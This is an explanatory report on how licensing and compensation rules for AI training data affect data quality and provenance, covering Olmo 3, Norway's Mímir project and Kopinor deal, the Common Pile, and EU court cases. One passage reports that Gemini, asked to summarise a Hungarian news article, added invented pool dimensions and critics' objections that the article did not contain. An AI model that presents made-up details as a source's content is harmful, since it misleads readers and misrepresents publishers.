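# How compensation and licensing rules for AI training data affect data quality and provenance

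## Training data and the four licensing regimes

AI training data is the text, images, sound and video from which an AI model learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes trillions of words in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Most of those words belong to somebody, such as a newspaper, a novelist or someone who wrote a product review. Training involves copying, and copyright gives copyright owners a claim over copies. Governments, courts and companies are now settling when developers must ask permission, whom they must pay and what they must disclose. Their decisions also affect which works developers obtain and what anyone can later find out about the origin of those works.

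### From web page to training mix

Most developers say little about their data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and gives a count at nearly every step. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracted the readable text, and simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English. About 15 per cent of the documents remained.

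The team next removed duplicates. Exact copies made up two-thirds of what was left. Near-duplicates, such as one article posted on several sites under different headers, made up 23 per cent of the remainder, and the team kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster. The team then cut long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents. A small program sorted these by topic and scored them for quality.

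In the last step, mixing, the Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of sources, and used their test scores to predict the best blend for the real model. The final mix had 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76 per cent came from web pages, 14 per cent from academic PDFs and 7 per cent from computer code. It had three times as many code tokens as the pool it was drawn from, because the team repeated the code, but it left out two-thirds of the web documents that had survived the earlier steps. Only about one in eighty of the original web documents reached the model. A rightsholder can therefore grant permission for work that is never used in training, while a small, well-regarded source can be repeated several times.

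### What counts as quality

Training data quality includes accuracy, coverage of many subjects, freshness, clean formatting, diversity, and the absence of machine-generated text, and no single filter measures all of these. The Olmo quality score, for example, comes from a classifier trained to prefer text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from a Reddit forum over ordinary web pages. The score is a reasonable proxy for clarity, but it doesn't measure whether a page is accurate.

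In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan gave each page nine scores, including coherence, completeness, knowledge and educational value, and measured how much ordinary filters lose. One standard rule discards any page in which fewer than 80 per cent of the characters are letters, which removes mathematics along with garbled text. The usual set of rules kept 32.6 per cent of the documents. Looser thresholds, with a bypass for mathematics, science and code, kept 87.3 per cent, and a second filter then removed the badly written ones. Small models trained on the result scored 1.8 per cent higher on average than models trained on well-known open alternatives. The gain is modest, but licensing raises the same problem as filtering, because removing data also changes the mix of what remains.

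Training data can be out of date for more mundane reasons. *Olmo 3* came out in December 2025, but its web pages stop at the end of 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Neither the Olmo team nor Li and colleagues list a step for detecting machine-written text, although unlabelled model output in a crawl can pass one model's mistakes to the next. Some developers add model output on purpose, so they at least know where that text came from. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a mid-sized model, lists large-scale synthetic data as one of four main sources, alongside web crawls, code and PDFs.

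### Provenance, and how it goes missing

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who owns it, on what terms a developer obtained it and how it changed along the way. A web crawler normally stores each page's address and the date of the visit, but the owner and the terms are harder to preserve. Text extraction drops footers, where many sites put their copyright notices. Deduplication keeps one of several copies, and under the Olmo team's rule that copy may well come from a site that reposted the article, so its address points to the wrong party. A publisher can close its pages through robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may fetch, but a crawler can still collect the text, without that restriction, from a copy on another site. Even the Olmo team, which publishes its data, released a reconstruction of the training mix.

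Developers also get much of their data from collections that other people compiled. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application using that model, across Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, and the code-hosting site GitHub. They focused on permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the licence text and the owner's notice are included with the work. Of the datasets labelled with such a licence, 96.5 per cent lacked the text. Where a dataset did include both text and notice, only 27.59 per cent of the models trained on it kept the notice, and only 5.75 per cent of applications kept the notice of a compliant model. These chains are better documented than most of the field, since only 7.1 per cent of Hugging Face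 models declare their training data, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Documentation is also poor in music, where 43 of 105 rows in the tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) give only a code meaning undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data.

One way to preserve provenance is to write the record into the file itself. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) proposes this for images because records in separate files commonly get lost. This works as long as the file stays intact, but pretraining pipelines cut text up, so somebody has to keep the record alongside the text and have a reason to pay for doing so. A duty to pay rightsholders is one such reason, since nobody can divide the money accurately without knowing whose work was used.

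### Who has to act

There are four competing kinds of rule for this copying, and they are easiest to tell apart by who has to act.

Under an opt-out, a developer may use a work unless its rightsholder objects in the required way. Private deals and collective licences are both forms of opt-in, so the developer needs agreement first. A private deal is a contract between one developer and one rightsholder or platform. A collective licence comes from a collecting society, an organisation that licenses many rightsholders' works together and shares out the fees. Each rightsholder agrees once, by joining. The law grants a compulsory licence at a set price, and rightsholders cannot refuse it.

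An extended collective licence is a hybrid in which the law extends a collecting society's licence to rights holders of the same kind who aren't members, unless they opt out. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, explains that the society must usually show that it already represents a substantial number of owners. The report also explains that the society negotiates prices in the market, whereas the government sets them under a compulsory licence.

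A hypothetical example shows how much the default can matter. Of 1,000 rightsholders, 100 are organisations, such as publishers, and 900 are individuals. In each group, 40% would rather keep their work out of training. Getting the outcome it prefers is worth €5,000 to an organisation and €20 to an individual. Learning the rule and filing the form take time worth €50, so the organisations act on their preferences and the individuals do nothing.

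Under an opt-out, the 40 unwilling organisations leave and the other 960 rightsholders stay, including 360 individuals who would rather be out. A collective licence gets the 60 willing organisations but misses 540 individuals who would have been happy to join. If a one-click form cuts the cost of acting to €10, everybody acts, and both rules cover the same 600 willing rightsholders. Private deals stay at 60 if a contract costs the developer €2,000 to negotiate and only an organisation's archive is worth that much to it.

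| Regime | What silence means | Included when acting costs €50 | Included when acting costs €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Yes | 960 | 600 |
| Private deals | No | 60 | 60 |
| Collective licence | No | 60 | 600 |
| Extended collective licence | Yes | 960 | 600 |
| Compulsory licence | Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The mix of contributors changes along with the total. At €50, the opt-out leaves a pool that is 94 per cent individuals and has lost two-fifths of its professional publishers, while the collective licence leaves only publishers. Real people's decisions would also depend on the terms. An opt-out usually pays nothing, so more people would refuse it than would refuse a paid licence.

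### Permission and delivery

The right to copy a work does not guarantee access to a usable copy. A developer with a compulsory licence may still lack the text of a paywalled article if the law does not require the publisher to hand over the files, while a scraper may have the text without the right to copy it.

The academic PDFs in the Olmo mix illustrate the benefit of having publishers deliver files directly. The team's crawler identified itself, obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls, and it collected 238 million documents. The team then converted them to plain text, discarded the ones that converted badly, and removed duplicates, private information and junk, which left 108 million. Publishers' own files would have spared the team much of that work and would probably have included the author and date.

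The U.S. Copyright Office notes that licensors advertise their data as new, curated and clean, and cites Apple's description of licensed material as diverse, high-quality and long. The Office's *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* observes that developers typically buy licences for content they cannot easily get from the open web. If so, much of what they pay for is delivery of the content. The paper also identifies a drawback for readers, which is that if developers pay only for locked pages, more owners will lock their pages.

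### Why bargains fail

Transaction costs are what it costs, beyond the price, to find the owner, agree terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, start from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient arrangement whoever held the rights at the start. The €10 column above roughly illustrates that situation. In practice, rightsholders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, by the count Jurcys and Fenwick cite, while millions of people have something on the web. Jurcys and Fenwick propose letting AI agents bargain on creators' behalf, which would in effect push the cost of acting towards zero.

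Companies disagree about how costly and difficult it would be to license training data. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the venture capital firm a16z predicted that anything more than a negligible payment would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Meta argued that nobody could locate the owners of casual writing such as online reviews. Getty Images, a picture library, answered that licences for training at scale are already on sale. Meta and Getty can both be right, because Getty can license a huge catalogue in one contract, while no single party holds the rights to a million hobbyists' reviews. Collective licensing is an attempt to create such a rights holder, and the Office expects it to replace thousands or millions of separate transactions with a manageable number. A compulsory licence removes the negotiation, but the Office warns that proceedings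 to set rates and divide the money can take years, and the administrators still have to find the people they owe.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and that anyone who can examine it can copy it. Examining the data also cannot establish whether the seller had the right to sell it.

Hold-up occurs when one side has spent money it cannot recover and the other side then raises its price. A developer cannot easily remove a work from a trained model, so a rightsholder who wins a claim after training may be able to demand far more than it could have before. Developers can gain similar leverage over publishers. Some pay partly in credits for their own AI services, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that a publisher that builds those services into its systems then finds it expensive to leave.

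A selection effect is a skew that arises because the works that get through a process differ from those that do not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the Copyright Office that under a licensing requirement developers would sign with the most prominent and most litigious owners and end up with a less varied dataset. The group has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the invented example shows the same skew even though nobody in it behaves badly. Selection also affects who gets paid. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, seven paid the people who created the data.

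### What the law already allows

Rightsholders can sell permission to train on their work only where the law requires that permission. In the United States, this depends on fair use, a defence that courts weigh case by case. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Copyright Office considers noncommercial research that cannot reproduce the works in its output likely to be fair, and copying from pirate sources to make competing content unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available, with many uses in between. The European Union has a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder opts out. Japan has no opt-out. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the expression in a work, including commercial training, unless they would unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Singapore's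 Copyright Act 2021 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational data analysis, even if a contract forbids it. A Singaporean publisher therefore has little permission to sell for training, but it can still charge for access to paywalled work.

Because the four regimes differ so much, comparing them requires asking the same questions of each. Which works drop out of the data a developer obtains, and in what condition do the remaining files arrive? What record of their origin survives, and who has a reason to keep it? Who gains bargaining power: large rightsholders, small ones, intermediaries or developers? How do the rules affect the reliability of models and their traceability, which is the ability to connect a model or one of its outputs to the data behind it?

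## How copyrighted text affects model performance: two experiments

A licensing rule harms a model only if it removes works that contain something the model could not learn elsewhere. Two groups have tried to measure this. A publicly funded consortium in Norway added publishers' books and newspapers to training text that lacked them, and tested whether models performed better. A team based mainly in North America trained models only on public-domain and openly licensed text, then compared them with models of the same size trained on unlicensed data.

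### Norway's Mímir project

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers told their government that they expected payment if developers trained generative models on their members' work. On 8 December, the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library of Norway for evidence on which to base a compensation scheme, according to *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The Library led the resulting project, Mímir, with NTNU and the University of Oslo. NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* reports that newspaper and literary rightsholders followed the work through meetings and could influence it to some extent. Their involvement helped to prepare the later negotiations, but it also gave parties with a financial interest in the results some say in the test.

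The consortium built a base corpus without the material that publishers control, and an extended corpus that included it. It trained models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using the design of Mistral 7B, an open model. Some runs started from scratch and others from Mistral's trained parameters. The consortium also trained a base model further on newspapers, non-fiction or fiction alone, to separate their effects. The tests were in Norwegian and covered skills including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, world knowledge, common sense, summarisation and translation.

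Adding books and newspapers together tended to raise scores. Newspapers and non-fiction helped, while fiction seemed to make the models worse.

The fiction result may partly reflect the choice of tests. Tests of knowledge, comprehension and translation favour a model trained on a lot of factual prose, and novels contain little of it. A test of dialogue or storytelling might have ranked the collections differently.

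Some of the gain may come from quantity alone, because Norwegian text is scarce and adding a collection increases the amount of it as well as changing its character. Mistral has also never published a full list of its training data, so the models that started from its weights may already have learned from some of the Norwegian press. The models trained from scratch therefore give a cleaner comparison.

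### What Norway agreed to pay

The Library and the rightsholders' organisations used the Mímir results to agree on the principles of a deal in autumn 2024. NTNU credits the work with contributing to a decision by the Norwegian parliament. On 19 December 2025 the Library signed a contract with Kopinor, a Norwegian collecting society. The published text, Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), credits Mímir with establishing "the substantial value" of protected material for training. The price is 45 million kroner (about €4 million) for 2026 and rises with consumer prices after that. Kopinor calls the deal the first of its kind internationally.

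The payment covers newspaper text that is at least a year old. The licence excludes books, magazines, the weekly and specialised press, and all pictures and audio. The ministry's own experiment had found a benefit from non-fiction, so the agreement covers only part of the material that the evidence favoured. According to the National Library of Norway, the one-year limit is counted back from each model's release date, so a model released in June 2027 may be trained on newspapers up to June 2026. The delay protects publishers' sales of current news, but it also means that this source provides no training data from the year before a model's release.

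The contract relies on an extended collective licence. If the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation, the Library may also use the work of rightsholders whom Kopinor does not represent. Any affected rightsholder can withdraw their work from future training, but models that the Library has already trained and shared stay in circulation. If the extended licence does not cover the use, the Library and Kopinor split the cost of third-party claims equally.

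Withdrawals can skew the corpus, so the Library made it a condition that what remains be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If it no longer is, the Library can demand new terms or leave. Few licences treat the mix of contributors as something the buyer is paying for. The condition also gives large newspaper groups some leverage, since the departure of a few could undo the deal.

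The agreement also lets rightsholders submit a list of clearly identified items for removal every three months, for reasons such as defamation, privacy or copyright infringement. The Library must delete those items and keep a register of deletions that rightsholders can inspect. It must also tell Kopinor what the dataset contains so that Kopinor can distribute the fee. The Library may not share the corpus with third parties. A company that wants the text has to reach its own agreement with the rightsholders, after which the Library will help deliver the files.

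Anyone may use the models for free, including commercially, under a licence that the Library released in June 2026. The licence adapts Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, to prohibit users from deliberately trying to recreate training material or building services whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers.

### The Common Pile

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer could avoid negotiating licences by using only text that anyone may reuse. They accepted works in the public domain and works under licences that allow use, modification and sharing for any purpose. They therefore excluded works under the popular Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

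The collection draws on 30 sources and originally held 7.6 terabytes, of which 4.8 were code. Filtering for quality, language and duplicates cut it to 1.8 terabytes, mostly by removing code. That is about 460 billion tokens at the team's rate of about four bytes per token, or roughly a thirteenth of the final Olmo 3 mix. To reach a trillion training tokens, the team trained the model on each of the better sources six times.

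The checks on licences were unusually strict. To avoid licence laundering, in which someone reposts a work they don't own under an open licence, the team used only sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. It rejected OpenAlex, a large index of research papers, because of doubts about its licence data. For web pages, the team used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. Many matches were false, since a page may credit one openly licensed photograph and keep all rights in its text, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where every page carried an open licence. It also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos from more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material.

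The resulting training mix is unusually heavy in academic and technical text. Academic papers from a single collection make up 27 per cent, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 13 per cent and code another 13 per cent. General web pages supply 9 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in Olmo 3. News supplies 0.038 per cent, from 20 outlets that include Global Voices, the Russian exile site Meduza and the Iranian agency Tasnim. Most of the books are out of copyright, which in the United States meant published before 1929, and the recent ones are largely open-access monographs and textbooks. About a fifth of the mix is conversation, mostly technical questions and discussions of software. Personal blogs, hobbies and sport barely appear.

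### Why a licence label is not enough

The manual checking was necessary because the labels on public datasets are often wrong. For *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. For each dataset, reviewers looked for a licence that its creators had attached to the data itself, then compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, an index of research.

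The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. After the manual review, that figure fell to about 30 per cent. The licence labels were too permissive in 29 per cent of cases on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code.

Those error rates include cases where the true licence forbids commercial use and the site gives no licence. Hugging Face labelled 462 datasets as allowing commercial use, which is the kind of label a company would rely on. The reviewers confirmed 176 of these labels. Another 122 of the datasets were restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and the reviewers could find no licence for the remaining 164. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

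An accurate licence label can also mislead. FineWeb, a widely used collection of web pages, has an open licence that covers the compilation, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that the individual pages still belong to the people who wrote them. Datasets also lack complete licence documents far more often than software does. Jewitt and colleagues found complete documents in 74.2 per cent of permissively licensed applications on GitHub, compared with 2.3 per cent of datasets.

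Obeying the true licences also changes what a model can learn. In the 2023 audit, the restricted datasets covered more tasks and topics than the commercially usable ones, and restrictions were especially common in creative writing, reasoning and several language families with less data. Of the datasets released in 2023, 61 per cent were restricted, compared with an average of about 20 per cent in earlier years. Much of that rise comes from text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms prohibit using its output to build competing models, and the auditors counted this as a non-commercial restriction, although they note that it may not bind third parties.

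### How the Comma models scored

Kandpal and colleagues first ran a small controlled test. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus, and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The model trained on their own corpus scored 40.8. Models trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora scored between 36.2 and 37.6, and the one trained on the Pile, an older collection of mixed legal status, scored 39.6. The model trained on FineWeb scored highest, at 43.7.

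They then trained two full-sized models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. One was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The table compares them with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which have the same number of parameters and similar training budgets, and with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Llama 1 | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
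|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in an everyday scene) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Average without the two coding tests | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 |

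Averaged over all 11 tests, Comma beats both Llama models, and the trillion-token version ranks first among the six models in its class. Without the two coding tests, that version drops to fifth. Programmers have released a lot of code under open licences, so a corpus restricted to open licences teaches coding well. The coding scores raise the average enough to obscure a deficit of almost 14 points on HellaSwag.

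Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links performance on HellaSwag to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, so the models' loss on this test shows that they lacked this kind of text. Meta argued to the U.S. Copyright Office that no one could locate the owners of such casual online writing. Deals with newspaper groups or book publishers would do little to replace it, and an opt-out or a compulsory licence would do more for this part of a model's ability than private deals could.

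The results for the two-trillion-token model probably understate how well a model trained on open text can perform. Training ran through the same mix twice, so some sources appeared as many as 16 times, and repetition at that level tends to bring diminishing returns.

### Open corpora since the Common Pile

A second controlled comparison is less favourable to the Comma data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) used an identical recipe to train models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine corpora. Six of the corpora had mixed or unspecified licences and three were permissively licensed: the Comma data, the English part of Common Corpus, and the newer MixtureVitae. At every size, models trained on the Comma data or Common Corpus performed worse than those trained on any of the six corpora with mixed or unspecified licences.

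The Pile was one of the six, so this result contradicts the earlier finding that the Comma data was better than the Pile. The two teams used different tests and different training lengths (28 billion versus 300 billion tokens), and either difference could explain the disagreement. Together, the results suggest that the Comma data is roughly as good as older mixed collections and clearly worse than the best filtered web text.

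MixtureVitae did much better, averaging 0.56 on 11 tests at 1.7 billion parameters. FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational pages, averaged 0.57, the Comma data 0.50 and Common Corpus 0.47. Nearly all of MixtureVitae's success came from MMLU and a test of common sense, and models that have seen a lot of questions and instructions do better on both. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu averaged 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59.

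MixtureVitae also defines permissive data more loosely, as it includes a large amount of text written by AI models. Kandpal and colleagues had excluded such text because courts and lawmakers have not settled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The corpus that comes closest to matching unlicensed web data therefore has the more doubtful provenance.

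*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on reducing the copyright risk of language models, introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile. TinyComma was the best open model of its size, but it scored below the larger Comma models and below models trained on unlicensed text.

Other teams have built corpora for languages that the Common Pile filters out. Gienapp, Schröder and colleagues (2025) gathered 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources for *The German Commons*, and describe openly licensed text outside English as critically scarce. The figures for Dutch support this. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) assembled the *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, which they call the biggest permissively licensed Dutch corpus, with 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other pretraining corpus contains. They added 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of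 code and 48 billion of German and Danish, so the new Dutch text is about 7 per cent of the total.

Models trained only on openly licensed text are still well behind the leading models. The better Comma model, from 2025, roughly matches Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and trails Qwen3 8B by 14 points on average. Newer models have since overtaken Qwen3. Some of that 14-point gap arises because Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens, but a developer limited to open licences could not match that number without repeating the same text dozens of times. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, however, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

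### From small models to large ones

The largest models in these experiments have 7 billion parameters, and leading developers train much bigger ones on far more text. Results at one size do not reliably carry over to another. In the nine-corpus comparison, MixtureVitae ranked eighth at the smallest model size and fourth at the largest, so a developer who tested only the smallest models would have rejected it. The gaps between the corpora also widened as the models grew.

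For copyrighted text, the direction of the error is unclear. A larger model can store rarer facts, so it might gain more than a small one from specialist books and local newspapers. But it is also trained on much more of the web, which may contain the same facts in other people's words, and losing the originals would then matter less. Large developers can also make up for missing pretraining text with fine-tuning or with text generated by other models. Mímir and Comma cannot settle this because neither project trained models at several sizes up to the scale large developers use.

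The choice of tests also limits the conclusions. News made up 0.038 per cent of Comma's training mix, and the model still had the highest average score in its class. But the benchmarks consist of fixed questions about school science, common sense, general knowledge and coding. None tests whether a model knows what happened last month, who won a council election or whether a company has changed its chief executive, so news could still be useful. The 11 tests in the nine-corpus study have similar gaps, and Nezhurina and colleagues list factuality, long documents, open-ended writing and safety among the areas their suite does not fully cover. Books and journalism could plausibly matter for all four.

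An average score can also hide a decline in one language. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and the much less common Nynorsk. If nine-tenths of a test's questions were in Bokmål, a ten-point fall in Nynorsk would lower the overall score by only one point, which could pass for noise. Both controlled comparisons used corpora that were entirely or almost entirely English, so their results don't show how smaller languages are affected. Mímir is a better guide for those languages, and there publishers' text did help in Norwegian, where developers have fewer substitutes.

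The experiments also measure the effect of whole collections. They can support a payment to Norwegian newspapers as a group, but they give no figure for any one newspaper, and removing one would probably change the scores too little to measure. Other researchers have run narrower tests, such as removing only the sites that block AI crawlers or adding only pirated books, but these also cover large groups of works. Kopinor has to divide its 45 million kroner on some other basis, which is why it needs the Library's information about what the corpus contains.

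## The European Union's opt-out and disclosure rules

The National Library of Norway pays for the newspapers in its corpus and has to tell Kopinor what the corpus contains. By contrast, the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets a developer copy a newspaper's open web pages for automated analysis without asking or paying, unless the newspaper objects. The EU's 2024 AI Act added disclosure duties, partly so that rightsholders could find out whether a developer had used their work.

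### Articles 3 and 4 of the copyright directive

The directive defines text and data mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine for any purpose, including commercial ones, so most AI companies depend on it.

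Articles 3 and 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive both require lawful access. Open web pages meet this condition, as do journals that the user's university subscribes to. A developer that wants a newspaper's paywalled archive must first pay the newspaper for access. Article 4 lets developers keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires. A developer that deletes its copies on time may destroy the best evidence of what it used, unless it keeps a separate log.

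To opt out of Article 4, a rightsholder must reserve use of the work expressly and in an appropriate way, which for online material means in a machine-readable form. The directive does not list acceptable formats. In *Yes, But Not Always*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) compare ten existing or proposed signals, from robots.txt to TDMRep, a protocol for reserving mining rights. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. TDMRep was the main signal for at most 1.73 per cent of opt-outs in any of the five countries, while more than 93 per cent relied on robots.txt.

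### The Hamburg courts and LAION

LAION, a German non-profit, built a public dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images for training image generators. The dataset included a picture belonging to the photographer Robert Kneschke. He sued LAION, which had downloaded the picture from a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

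The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. It held that compiling a dataset to give it away is a non-commercial purpose, whatever companies later do with it (Pesch 2025, *The case of LAION*). The Higher Regional Court upheld the result on 10 December 2025, relying on Germany's version of Article 4 as well (law firm CMS, *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*). The case has since gone to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

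If the ruling stands, a non-profit can collect works under Article 3, which does not let rightsholders opt out, and publish the result for companies to use. The companies make their own copies, so they still need Article 4 and have to respect opt-outs. How easily they can do that depends on the dataset. LAION published links and captions, so a company has to visit each website to fetch the picture and can check the site's robots.txt then. A company that downloads a ready-made text corpus never visits the original sites, so it will miss any opt-outs the compiler did not record.

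### Objections in plain language

Kneschke also argued that the agency's terms of use were a valid opt-out. The appeal court ruled that a reservation in plain language was not enough, judging by what crawlers could read in 2021, when LAION collected the picture, heise online's *AI Training* reports. An Amsterdam court treated a reservation as an instruction to machines, while the lower Hamburg court had suggested that a statement written for people could be enough. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, this conflict cannot last.

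In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, suggested that terms of use could count as an opt-out if crawlers at the time reliably understand them, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The same wording could then be invalid as an opt-out in 2021 but valid in 2026. Developers would need a dated copy of each site's terms as well as its robots.txt, and most have probably not kept both.

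Counting objections in terms pages as opt-outs would affect few websites. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005 and 0.092 per cent of sites object in their terms pages, and that counting the German sites that object only there would add about 5 per cent to Germany's opt-outs. But one stock agency's terms can cover millions of photographs.

A larger share of opt-outs raises a different legal question, still unsettled, about whether a platform's default counts as the rightsholder's own decision. Shoptet, an e-commerce platform popular in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, refuses AI training on its customers' behalf unless they change a setting. It added this refusal to their robots.txt files in August or September 2026, and Lawenda traces 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs and 70 per cent of Slovak ones to Shoptet's template.

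### Memorised song lyrics in Munich

Article 4 covers copying for analysis, which raises the question of whether it also covers a trained model that can recite a work. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced on request. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025.

Following the first LAION judgment, the court distinguished between compiling the training data, training the model and using the model afterwards. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court reasoned that memorised lyrics no longer serve any mining purpose, so they amount to a copy that remains inside the model, which the exception does not protect.

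This is a first-instance judgment, and a higher court could disagree with it. If it stands, a developer that obeyed every opt-out could still infringe because its model memorised a work whose owner never objected. Models are most likely to memorise text that recurs in the training data, and popular lyrics appear on hundreds of sites. Removing duplicates reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The ruling also gives developers a reason to find out which works their models can reproduce. They can test this by prompting, even if they have lost the record of where the text came from. Collecting societies also gain some leverage, since GEMA can bring a case that few songwriters could afford alone.

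### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject comes from Like Company, a Hungarian business that runs free news sites funded by advertising. Like Company claims that Google trained the Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two on training and two on the answers. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to, and they have only begun to deliberate.

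Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also noted that the special right the EU gives press publishers covers only online uses of their publications, and he does not regard training as an online use. He still gave his view that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, provided that developers avoid obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries, do not break through technical barriers, and respect opt-outs. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on training are provisional.

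Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers, which is why Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) described the opinion as a defeat. Gemini uses retrieval, which means it fetches current web pages to help answer a question. In his view, Google can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot gets round a paywall or a block on bots to reach an article, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone remains free to repeat the facts in the article. Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026) reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly licensed them for chatbots.

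Like Company offered one example, and Szpunar doubts that it meets his test. One of its sites had reported that a Hungarian singer hoped to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that held 1,000 cubic metres, and it mentioned objections from critics. The article contained none of these details, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. The press right protects a publisher's expression, so it offers no remedy when a chatbot presents invented details as a summary of the publisher's work.

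Retrieval is easier to police than training because the system fetches a particular page at a particular moment, so the operator can log which article was used for which answer. Even so, publishers may find these rights hard to sell. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, but no competition authority has found that they can.

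### The AI Act's copyright policy and code of practice

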